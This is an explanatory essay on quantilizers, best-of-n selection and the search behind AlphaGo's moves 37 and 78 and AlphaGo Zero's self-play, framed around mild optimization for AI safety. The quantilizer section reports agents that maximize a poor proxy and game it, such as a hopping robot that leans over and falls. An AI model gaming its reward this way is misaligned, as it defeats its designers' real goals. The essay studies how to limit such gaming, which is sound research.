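# How much search lies behind AI discoveries that the system's own policy rated improbable

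## Base policies, selection and mild optimizers

Since 2016, several AI systems have produced moves, computer programs and mathematical proofs that their learned policies would seldom have proposed on their own. Each system generated many candidates, scored them and kept the best. The most famous case is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. These results matter for AI safety because one proposal for making a powerful agent safe is to keep it close to a distribution of ordinary, trusted behaviour. An agent constrained this way might never have found move 37. How much it would have missed depends on how much the learned policy, the search and the scoring method contributed to each discovery.

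### Policy, search and evaluator in a small example

An old chess puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Suppose a program puts one queen in each row and picks each queen's column at random. That rule is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible output. It can produce 8⁸ = 16,777,216 arrangements, all equally likely, and 92 of them solve the puzzle, so about one attempt in 182,000 succeeds.

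This policy is also the program's base policy (or prior), since it proposes arrangements before anything filters them. In the systems that made the famous discoveries, the base policy is a neural network, but it also proposes candidates. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate, here a few lines of code that count the pairs of queens attacking each other. Selection means keeping the candidates with the highest scores. Search is the whole process of generating and examining candidates, often in steps where earlier results guide later ones. Drawing whole boards at random until one passes is a crude search. A program that fills the board row by row, and steps back whenever a row has no safe square, solves the puzzle after trying fewer than a thousand squares.

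If the base policy produces a result with probability p, that result takes log₂(1/p) bits of selection. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of random draws needed to find it. A solution to the queens puzzle takes about 17.5 bits under the random policy, and a 1-in-10,000 event takes about 13.3.

The number of bits of search depends on the policy as much as on the result. If the program learns never to use the same column twice, only 40,320 arrangements remain, including all 92 solutions. One try in 438 then succeeds, which is 8.8 bits of search. This is almost nine bits fewer than before, because training has moved that work into the policy.

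The useful figure is the probability of getting any output at least as good as the one found, because the probability of one exact output can be tiny even when that output is bad. Under the random policy, every arrangement of the queens, including the hopeless ones, has a probability of 1 in 16.8 million, or 24 bits. Similarly, any particular page of text is very improbable under a language model, even if it contains no discovery.

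### Taylor's quantilizer

Theorists often model an agent as an expected utility maximizer, which scores every available action by how good its outcome should be on average and takes the one with the highest score. This causes trouble when the score leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gave the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market but whose utility function doesn't include the harm of causing a crash. Her paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) and presented at a workshop in early 2016, describes a mild optimizer, an agent that pursues its goal only to a limited degree.

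A quantilizer takes a utility function, a base distribution over actions, which Taylor calls γ, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a share q of the probability in γ. If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, only the part of that action's probability above the cutoff counts. The quantilizer then draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability that counts for each. With q = 1, it reproduces γ. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under γ.

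The slice is measured by probability under γ, so a thousand strange strategies that γ almost never produces make up almost none of it, however well they score. Taylor suggested that γ might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. MIRI gave the example of an AI system tasked with curing cancer. A plan to lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness might score highly under a carelessly written utility function, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to pick it because people hardly ever do such things. One objection to agents that merely look for a good enough action is that they might decide to build a maximizer. A quantilizer avoids this for the same reason, as long as γ gives a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer.

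Taylor wanted the design to guarantee protection against harms that nobody had managed to write down. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) describes the underlying problem as "Extremal Goodhart's Law", in which a proxy for what one wants may work well over ordinary actions but fail when an agent pushes it to an extreme. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that the utility function misses. The designer does not know c, but has some reason to think that the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, meaning actions drawn from γ, is tolerable. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that average.

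The proof is short, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets it out in two steps. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. The first step is to show that

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

Inside the slice the two sides are equal, because the quantilizer keeps the proportions of γ and scales them up so that a total of q becomes a total of 1. Below the slice Q(a) is zero. For an action on the boundary only part of γ(a) counts, so Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q there too. The second step multiplies by the cost and adds up over all actions:

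E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

Here E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's choices, and E_γ is the average over the base distribution. The second step requires only that c is never negative. For example, suppose the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

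No other strategy does better with the same information. If an agent picks some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, it breaks the 1/q limit when the hidden cost falls entirely on that action. An agent that respects the limit for every possible cost function must therefore keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. It gets the most utility under those caps by giving the highest-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is quantilizing. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) adds that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour has no such guarantee when the range of actions is continuous, because it still tends to settle on one fixed action, which may carry an unlimited hidden cost.

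The assumption about signs is the weak point. If the hidden part of an action's value can be either a large benefit or a large harm, the two may cancel in the average over γ, and a quantilizer can lose the benefits and keep the harms. Carey proved that when hidden values have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. When hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain optimization or plain imitation gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing is worse than both. Taylor knew of this difficulty and showed that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games, where the risks of many mild choices can multiply.

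Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a deliberately poor proxy for the true score. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The agents that maximized the proxy gamed it in all three games (the robot leaned over and fell), and the quantilizers, trained on the better-scoring human demonstrations, beat them on the true score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three to which the guarantee applied. These experiments were small and used approximate quantilizers, so I would not rely much on them; the theorem is better support for quantilizers.

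### An action with a base probability of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the best available action has a probability of p = 1/10,000 under the base distribution, and the evaluator ranks it first. The values in the table are calculated from the formula Q(a) = γ(a)/q.

| q | Chance that the quantilizer picks the action | Limit on expected cost, as a multiple of the base distribution's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
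| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 |

The two right-hand columns rise together. At q = 0.01, the action only has to rank in the top 1%, but the quantilizer picks it only 1 time in 100. At q = 1/10,000, the quantilizer picks it every time if it ranks first, but the guarantee then allows 10,000 times the base distribution's expected cost. A mild optimizer can find a rare action reliably only if its guarantee is loosened in proportion to the action's rarity.

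The right-hand column gives an upper bound, and the actual harm may be far lower. A brilliant move in a board game harms nobody, but the guarantee can't take that into account because it has to hold however hidden harm is distributed across moves, including when all of it comes from the brilliant move.

### Best-of-n

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One obstacle is that nobody can list and rank everything a language model might write. Best-of-n only requires sampling from the model, which is easy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as drawing n independent outputs from the base policy, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good as a quantilizer.

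The chance that n draws include the rare action at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 draws that is just under 1%, nearly the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With 10,000 draws it is about 63%, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000 draws. Best-of-n also limits expected cost. It can only return an action that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing action a in n attempts is at most n·γ(a), so its expected cost is at most n times that of the base distribution. When the limit for both methods is 10,000 times the base distribution's expected cost, the quantilizer takes the top-ranked action every time and best-of-n takes it 63% of the time.

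Researchers who use best-of-n usually measure its distance from the base policy differently, using the KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀, this is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. Swapping the two policies generally gives a different number. A policy that always returns one output of base probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the base policy, which equals that output's bits of selection when the logarithm is base 2. A quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q) if the boundary of its slice falls between two actions.

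The literature long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, for the KL divergence of best-of-n. The derivation treats each draw as a percentile u between 0 and 1 in the evaluator's ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two distributions is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u for the best draw, and that average is −1/n. For n = 10,000 the formula gives about 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits.

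Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, best-of-n returns heads almost every time once n is large. The KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit because it doesn't account for repeated outputs. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to include a repeat, which is often true of long texts.

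One of their constructed examples closely resembles the rare action above. It has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the KL divergence soon levels off because best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs. It rises again only around n = 10,000, when the draws begin to include the rare one. The formula's value keeps rising between these points, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that selection was steadily changing the policy's behaviour.

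A low KL divergence also gives a much weaker guarantee than the quantilizer's limit. An agent could follow the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise take an action that the base policy would choose once in a billion times. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.15, because the measure averages over everything the agent does. Yet it would take that action ten million times as often as the base policy, and if all the hidden cost came from that action, the expected cost would rise by the same factor.

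Beirami and colleagues also analysed a procedure that keeps drawing until an output reaches a fixed score. Its outputs follow the same distribution as those of a quantilizer whose cutoff is that score. If a share q of the base policy's outputs qualifies, the procedure needs 1/q draws on average, or 10,000 if the only qualifying output is a 1-in-10,000 action. They found that best-of-n balances quality and KL divergence better, while drawing until a fixed score is reached raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

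### Three questions for every case

So far the evaluator has ranked every candidate correctly. Suppose instead that it passes every real solution but also one in 1,000 wrong candidates, and that one candidate in 10,000 is a real solution. Ten thousand draws will contain about one real solution and about ten wrong candidates that pass, so about one in eleven passing candidates is real. Drawing more candidates does not raise that fraction, because false passes increase in proportion to true ones.

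Even a perfect evaluator gains less from each additional sample. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, in a model where true quality is normally distributed, the best of N samples lies on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.0 for 100 samples and 4.3 for 10,000. No method of selecting among the samples can beat this bound, and a method that relies on a faulty score may do much worse.

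To explain an improbable discovery, we therefore need to know which policy rated it improbable, since a model of human play, a network trained on the results of earlier search and a general language model can give the same output very different probabilities. We also need to know how many candidates the system examined, and whether it drew them independently or used earlier results to choose later ones. A result with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs no special explanation after a million independent draws, but it does after fifty. Finally, the explanation depends on how reliable the evaluator was. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, whereas a neural network that estimates who is winning a game can be wrong, and a search that examines enough positions will tend to find ones that the network misjudges.

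## AlphaGo in 2016: move 37 and move 78

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, four games to one.

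AlphaGo, playing Black, made move 37 in the second game. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth, where professionals hardly ever play a shoulder hit. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the documentary about the match, one commentator admits thinking the move was a mistake. Lee, who had gone out to smoke, came back and spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, by then an adviser to DeepMind, came to admire how the new stone connected Black's earlier ones. Lee resigned after 211 moves. The win alone is weak evidence that move 37 was good, since 174 moves followed it, but the move came to symbolize the match. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive,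 Hassabis (2026), still treated it as the sign that AI was ready to start on real scientific problems.

### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". In the documentary, a member of the AlphaGo team says he checked the program after the professional commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would have chosen the move, and found that the program also gave a human very little chance of playing it. The figure therefore comes from AlphaGo's model of human play, not from a count of human games. Google DeepMind's current page on the program, *AlphaGo*, omits "by a human" and gives 1 in 10,000 as the chance of the move "being used", which a reader could mistake for the chance that AlphaGo would play it. The complete program did play it, and may have been almost certain to do so, as far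 as anyone outside DeepMind knows.

The model of human play was a neural network called the policy network. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. For each position, they adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the human had chosen. The version that AlphaGo used in play picked the human's move as its first choice in about 55% of test positions. That is a good score for Go, but it doesn't show whether humans play moves that the network rates at 1 in 10,000 about that often.

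With 36 stones already on the board, Black had about 325 empty points to choose from, so a player choosing at random would have picked move 37 about once in 325 attempts. This is 8.3 bits of selection, against 13.3 for the policy network, which had learned to avoid the move and gave it about one-thirtieth of the probability it would have under random choice. The hard part was recognizing that the move was good, since a program without any policy could have made it a candidate simply by listing every legal move.

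Any particular move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is rare, but strong players may well make some move that improbable in most games. Suppose 200 of the legal moves in a position each have that probability. Together they have a probability of 2%, so a human would play one of them about once in 50 turns.

AlphaGo's designers had a stronger network that they could have used instead. They took a copy of the policy network and trained it further by having it play against earlier versions of itself, rewarding it for winning. Without any search, this self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search took its prior from the weaker network. Silver and colleagues explained this, with a "presumably", by the variety of human play: humans choose among a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning puts everything on the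 single best one. A prior has to tell the search where to look, and a network that is confident about one move leaves the others with little attention. The human-trained network gave the search a broader list, though that list all but excluded move 37. (A network that later learned from self-play alone rates the move at about 25%.)

Silver and colleagues still used the self-play network to generate 30 million positions, each from a separate game that it played against itself, and trained a value network to predict the winner from the position. AlphaGo therefore relied on self-play for an important part of its judgement, although its proposed moves came from a model of human play.

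### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move a that is legal in a position s, the program stored a prior probability P(s,a), a count N(s,a) of how many simulations had passed through the move, and an average value Q(s,a). Values ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Each simulation had four stages:

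1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly followed the move with the highest total of Q + u, where u is a bonus for moves that it had explored little, until it reached the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: once more than a threshold number of simulations had passed through a move (40 in the published settings), the program added the resulting position to the tree. The policy network then gave every legal move in that position a prior.
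3. Evaluation: the value network estimated who would win from the position at the edge of the tree. A much faster and cruder policy also played the game out from there to the end, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo gave the two results equal weight.
4. Backup: the program passed these results back along the path that the simulation had taken, and updated the count and the average value of every move on it.

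The bonus follows this formula:

u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum under the square root is the number of simulations that have passed through any move b from the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. At first the prior largely decides which moves get attention. As simulations go through a move its own count rises and its bonus shrinks, so that its average value comes to matter more. The bonus of a neglected move, by contrast, keeps growing for as long as the program is looking at other moves. (Theorists have since read this rule as optimization with a penalty for leaving the prior.)

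When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations. Silver and colleagues preferred this rule to playing the move with the highest average value because it is less sensitive to outliers, such as a move that did well in a few lucky simulations. If the two criteria disagreed, the program searched for longer.

### How long a prior of 1 in 10,000 holds a move back

The published settings allow an estimate of how much move 37's low policy probability held it back in the search. The exploration constant c was 5. Before using the policy network's probabilities, AlphaGo raised each to the power 0.67 and rescaled them to add up to 1, which flattens the distribution and gives improbable moves a larger share.

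In a simplified position, ten ordinary moves might each have a probability of almost 10% and one rare move a probability of 1 in 10,000. Raising these to the power 0.67 gives about 0.214 for each ordinary move and 0.0021 for the rare one. Dividing by the total, about 2.14, leaves the ordinary moves at about 10% each and increases the rare one to about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose first that the program initially treats all eleven moves as equally good. Only the bonuses then matter, so the program tries the rare move once that move's prior of 0.001 exceeds 0.1/(1 + N), where N is the number of simulations each ordinary move has had. This takes about 100 simulations of each ordinary move, or 1,000 in all. Without the flattening, it would take about 10,000 simulations.

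The wait is longer if an untried move starts with a value of 0, meaning an even game, while the ordinary moves are averaging 0.2. The rare move's bonus now has to make up the difference. After N simulations in total that bonus is 5 × 0.001 × √N, and the ordinary moves still have a bonus of about 5/√N each. The rare move gets its turn when

0.005 · √N > 0.2 + 5/√N,

which is after about 3,300 simulations, or about 180,000 without the flattening. Silver and colleagues measured about 1,000 rollouts a second for each processor thread, so a machine with 48 processors could get through 180,000 in roughly four seconds. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors.

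Trying a move is only the beginning, because it must also end up with more simulations than any other. If the ten ordinary moves all have the same value, the rare one draws level when each of the eleven has N/11 simulations. At that point all of them must have equal totals of Q + u, which means that the rare move's value has to exceed the others' by

5 · √N · (0.1 − 0.001) / (N/11) ≈ 5.4/√N.

| Simulations | Lead needed in Q | Lead needed in chance of winning |
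|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.054 | 2.7 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.3 percentage points |

These leads would be almost the same if the rare move's prior were ten times lower. The low prior delays the program's first try of the move, but after that the choice depends on how well the move scores. In a search of a million simulations, the program can choose a move that the policy network rated as very improbable if it has an advantage of a third of a percentage point.

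The constants come from the match against Fan Hui, and DeepMind may have changed them before Seoul. A forum thread by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, includes notes on a talk that Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, gave in June 2016. According to these notes, the program that played Lee was version 18, which was three to four handicap stones stronger than version 13, the one in the published paper. It is also unclear whether Google's 1 in 10,000 is the network's raw probability or the flattened one. If it is flattened, the raw probability in this example would be about 1 in 300,000, which is 18 bits instead of 13.

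The paper is also ambiguous about the value 0.67. Its notation makes 0.67 an exponent, but Silver and colleagues call it a softmax temperature, and under the more common convention a temperature below 1 sharpens a distribution. In that case, the search would have started from a prior of about 1 in 300,000 for the rare move and needed roughly 300,000 simulations to try it, even with equal starting values. A large machine could still run that many in a minute.

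Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, doubted that the program was bound to play the move. Bailey reasoned that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its prior, and found nothing in the paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move even once. The formula does guarantee this if the search runs for long enough, because an untried move's bonus grows without limit. The example also suggests that the move's value only had to be a little higher than that of the alternatives. Bailey thought the high value must have come from the value network, since the rollouts imitate human play. That doesn't seem to follow, because a rollout starts from the position after move 37 and so can score the move highly however unlikely a human would be to play it.

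Google's post gives move 37's prior but not its value or its share of the simulations. Without those numbers, nobody can tell how much better AlphaGo's evaluators rated the move than the next candidate. If a more conventional move was nearly as good, a search limited to conventional moves would have lost little.

### What each component added

Silver and colleagues measured what AlphaGo's components contributed to its overall strength by holding a tournament between versions that lacked one or more of them, giving each version five seconds a move on a single machine. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The "weaker prior" in the table is a simple policy that relies on small local patterns of stones.

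| Version | Prior | Evaluator | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| No value network | Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| No policy network | Weaker prior | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | Weaker prior | Value network | 1,655 |
| No search | Policy network | None | 1,517 |
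| Rollouts only | Weaker prior | Rollouts | 1,457 |

Search and evaluation together added 1,373 points to the policy network, which fits move 37, a move the policy network would almost never have played by itself. But replacing the policy network with the weaker prior lowered the full program's rating by 813 points, even with the search and both evaluators still in place. The search therefore generally needed good proposals, whatever it did with move 37.

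These differences should not be turned into percentages of credit, because each part adds more when the others are present. Removing the value network lowers the rating by 474 points, removing the rollouts by 713 and removing the policy network by 813. These add up to 2,000, far more than the full program's lead over the policy network alone. Search also depends on the other parts. In the bottom row, a search with a crude prior and only rollouts to judge positions played slightly worse than the policy network did without search.

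Better move proposals could make the program weaker if they took too long. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network and averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when neither used search. It won only 5% when used inside the search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5 and the program evaluated far fewer positions.

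All these figures describe average strength over whole games. The evaluator could matter much more for a single strange move than the averages imply. The calculation for move 37 suggests this, because the search only had to spend a few simulations on the move, and after that the result depended on the score.

### Move 78

Lee played white in the fourth game, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. At move 78, Lee played a wedge in the middle of the board, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's. Google gave this move odds of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37. Commentators considered it brilliant and AlphaGo's answer, move 79, a mistake, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running report on the match (Hassabis, 2016). AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

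During the game, Hassabis also posted on Twitter that the mistake had come at move 79 but that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87", according to Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016). Inverse reported his clarification that such phrases referred to the value network's output. AlphaGo's evaluation therefore stayed high for about eight moves while its position worsened.

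In the March 2016 forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon argued that AlphaGo should have answered at L10, directly below the wedge, instead of at K10. If that is right, move 78 was beatable. L10 was hard to find, though. Another contributor said that a professional commenting on the game had missed it too.

A popular explanation of the loss is that AlphaGo's search had neglected the wedge because the move had a low prior. The program continued searching during its opponent's turn, and when the opponent moved, it kept the part of the tree below that move and discarded the rest. A player called Uberdude suggested in the thread that AlphaGo had a lot of analysis to reuse after an expected move but hardly any after the wedge.

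The selection formula shows how few simulations the wedge could have received. Suppose that it had a flattened prior of 1 in 1,000 and that, from White's side, it looked worse than the ordinary moves by 0.2, or ten percentage points. AlphaGo simulates such a move only when the move's bonus covers the gap, so after N simulations in total, the wedge would have received about 5 × 0.001 × √N / 0.2. For 100 million simulations, that is 250, and doubling it would require a search four times as long. Since 250 is above the threshold of 40, AlphaGo would have added the position after the wedge to its tree, but all the possible continuations would have shared those 250 simulations.

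AlphaGo could choose move 37 despite the same low prior because the move scored well as soon as the search tried it. If a move has a low prior and a poor early score, the search explores it almost no further, even if the score is wrong.

This plausibly explains why AlphaGo did not predict the wedge, but it explains move 79 less convincingly. Once Lee had played the wedge, its prior no longer mattered, because every new simulation started from a position that included it. Another contributor, yoyoma, pointed to a chart of AlphaGo's time per move, which showed that it had spent its usual minute or so on move 79. Since AlphaGo's evaluation did not fall until move 87, yoyoma thought a longer search would probably not have helped. AlphaGo also ran new searches at moves 81, 83 and 85, by which time any shortage of stored analysis should have disappeared.

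The hardware tests in the published paper support yoyoma. When Silver and colleagues ran the distributed version on almost two thirds fewer processors (428 instead of 1,202), with a similar cut in graphics chips, its rating fell by about 200 points, from 3,140 to 2,937. Losing AlphaGo's stored analysis for one move might have had a similar effect. That would make an error more likely, but it hardly explains why AlphaGo overestimated its position for eight moves.

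The explanation avoids this objection if the neglected moves were further down the tree, among White's best continuations after K10. Each step down divides the simulations among more moves, so a prior that is harmless for AlphaGo's own next move can make the search miss a reply several moves later. In the documentary, the team says AlphaGo's longest lines of analysis ran to 50 moves or more. The trouble appeared in the evaluation eight moves after move 79, well within that range, so AlphaGo must either have followed lines that bypassed the refutation or have reached the right positions and misjudged them.

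According to the notes in wineandgolover's thread, a slide in Huang's Leiden talk left open whether the answer to move 78 had been too deep in the tree, or whether the value network was weak there because its training set had too few similar positions. Huang added that the latest version answered the move correctly. The note-taker gathered that this was mostly due to more training.

Evidence from before the match suggests that the evaluator was at fault. Fan Hui had found what he called a big weakness while testing the program, and the team knew that AlphaGo could become "completely delusional" about whether a group of stones was alive or dead. Hsu (2020), summarizing an interview with David Silver, who led the research, reports that such holes appeared in roughly one game in five. Silver had predicted that AlphaGo might lose one game to Lee in this way, and it did. A fault this common in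 testing did not need a 1-in-10,000 move to trigger it, though Lee's wedge may have been an especially good way to do so.

In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, an interviewer asked Silver about these delusions, describing them as persistent holes in the program's evaluation. Silver replied that the team had started with 100 positions in which they occurred, and that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero judged all of them correctly after enough self-play training. A faulty evaluator is therefore the most likely main cause of the loss, but the policy may also have contributed, because the same training also changes which moves the search considers.

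## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: training the policy on what search finds

In 2016, AlphaGo's policy network did not learn from the searches the program ran during a game. If the position before move 37 had come up again, the network would have given the move the same probability, 1 in 10,000, and the search would have had to find it again. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained its policy on the results of its own searches. It started from random play, with the rules of Go but no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

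### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For a position s, the network produces p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). These outputs replace AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer uses rollouts. Its search still follows the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration bonus.

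Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before every move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and turns the number of simulations each move received into a list of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks its move at random in proportion to the simulations, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move with the most simulations.
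2. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, it takes over the self-play.

The quantity that the third step reduces is the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

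The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy gives each move a the same probability as the search did. The last term, with c = 0.0001, keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting.

The loop works because π is usually a much stronger policy than p, since it is p corrected by 1,600 simulations. Once the network has learned to propose the search's choices directly, the next search starts from better proposals and can find something better still. Training a policy in this way to propose what search previously had to find is called distillation. (Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this loop as a model for making AI systems more capable while keeping them safe.)

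Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the search uses 640 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 40%. If the network learned to match the target exactly, the move would take 1.3 bits of selection instead of 13.3, so training would have shifted 12 bits of selection from the search to the policy. The network can also apply what it has learned to similar positions that were never searched.

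The same process can make a good move harder to find. If the search never tries the move, its target probability is zero, so training lowers its probability further and later searches are less likely to try it.

### Noise that brings in improbable moves

To counter this, DeepMind added random noise to the priors at the root of the search, the position in which the program has to choose its move. In self-play, the prior of move a became

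P(a) = 0.75 · p_a + 0.25 · η_a.

For each search, the program draws new noise values η from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of numbers that add up to 1. DeepMind set the distribution's parameter to 0.03, low enough that most moves receive almost nothing and a few receive a lot. In a position with 325 legal moves, the noise adds at least one percentage point to the priors of about seven moves on average, so a given move has roughly a 2% chance of such a boost in any one search. For a move that the network rates at 1 in 10,000, the boost raises the prior to at least 100 times its usual value. Over millions of games, even a 2% chance gives the search many opportunities to try a neglected type of move.

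Raising a move's prior with noise does not guarantee that the search will explore it enough to judge it accurately. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns through the same loop on far less hardware. In informal tests, David Wu noticed that the search could drop a good move introduced by noise after a poor first evaluation. With KataGo's settings, if a move had a 1% prior after the noise and a first evaluation 0.2 below the leading moves, the selection formula would give it only one simulation in a search of 1,000. AlphaGo may have missed Lee Sedol's wedge in 2016 for the same reason.

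Wu made the search give a minimum number of simulations (five in this example) to every root move it had tried at all. Most moves that noise introduces are bad, so KataGo then subtracts the forced simulations from the training target unless the move has turned out well. Wu also found that short searches rarely depart much from the prior, so they are of little use for training the policy. KataGo therefore uses short searches for most self-play moves and trains only on the rest, which get a full search of 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later.

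### How much search still added after training

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained their largest version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. At about 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is roughly 9 trillion simulations. They then entered the program in a tournament with five seconds a move, along with a player that chose the network's most probable move without searching.

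| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017, with search) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016, with search) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015, with search) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the complete program that had used 176 graphics chips to beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, had a rating of only 1,517 without search, on roughly the same scale. Some of that improvement came from AlphaGo Zero's better network design rather than from the loop. In a separate test with identical training data, the newer type of network added over 600 rating points to the program with search, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

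Search still added 2,130 Elo points to the trained network. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. In 2016, search and evaluation had added 1,373 points to a much weaker policy, so distillation had not made search redundant. However, the hardware had changed, and the later search also had a better evaluator.

The 2,130-point difference comes from the value output as well as the search, because the player without search used only the policy. By 2022 the best Go policies were much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy network was competitive with top professionals without search.

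### Unknown corner sequences, chess and shogi

Over centuries, Go players have collected standard corner sequences called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several of them by itself in its first three days of training. About 47 hours in, the corner sequence it played most often began with an invasion at the 3-3 point, and human professionals often play it too. Later, AlphaGo Zero played a previously unknown variation more often.

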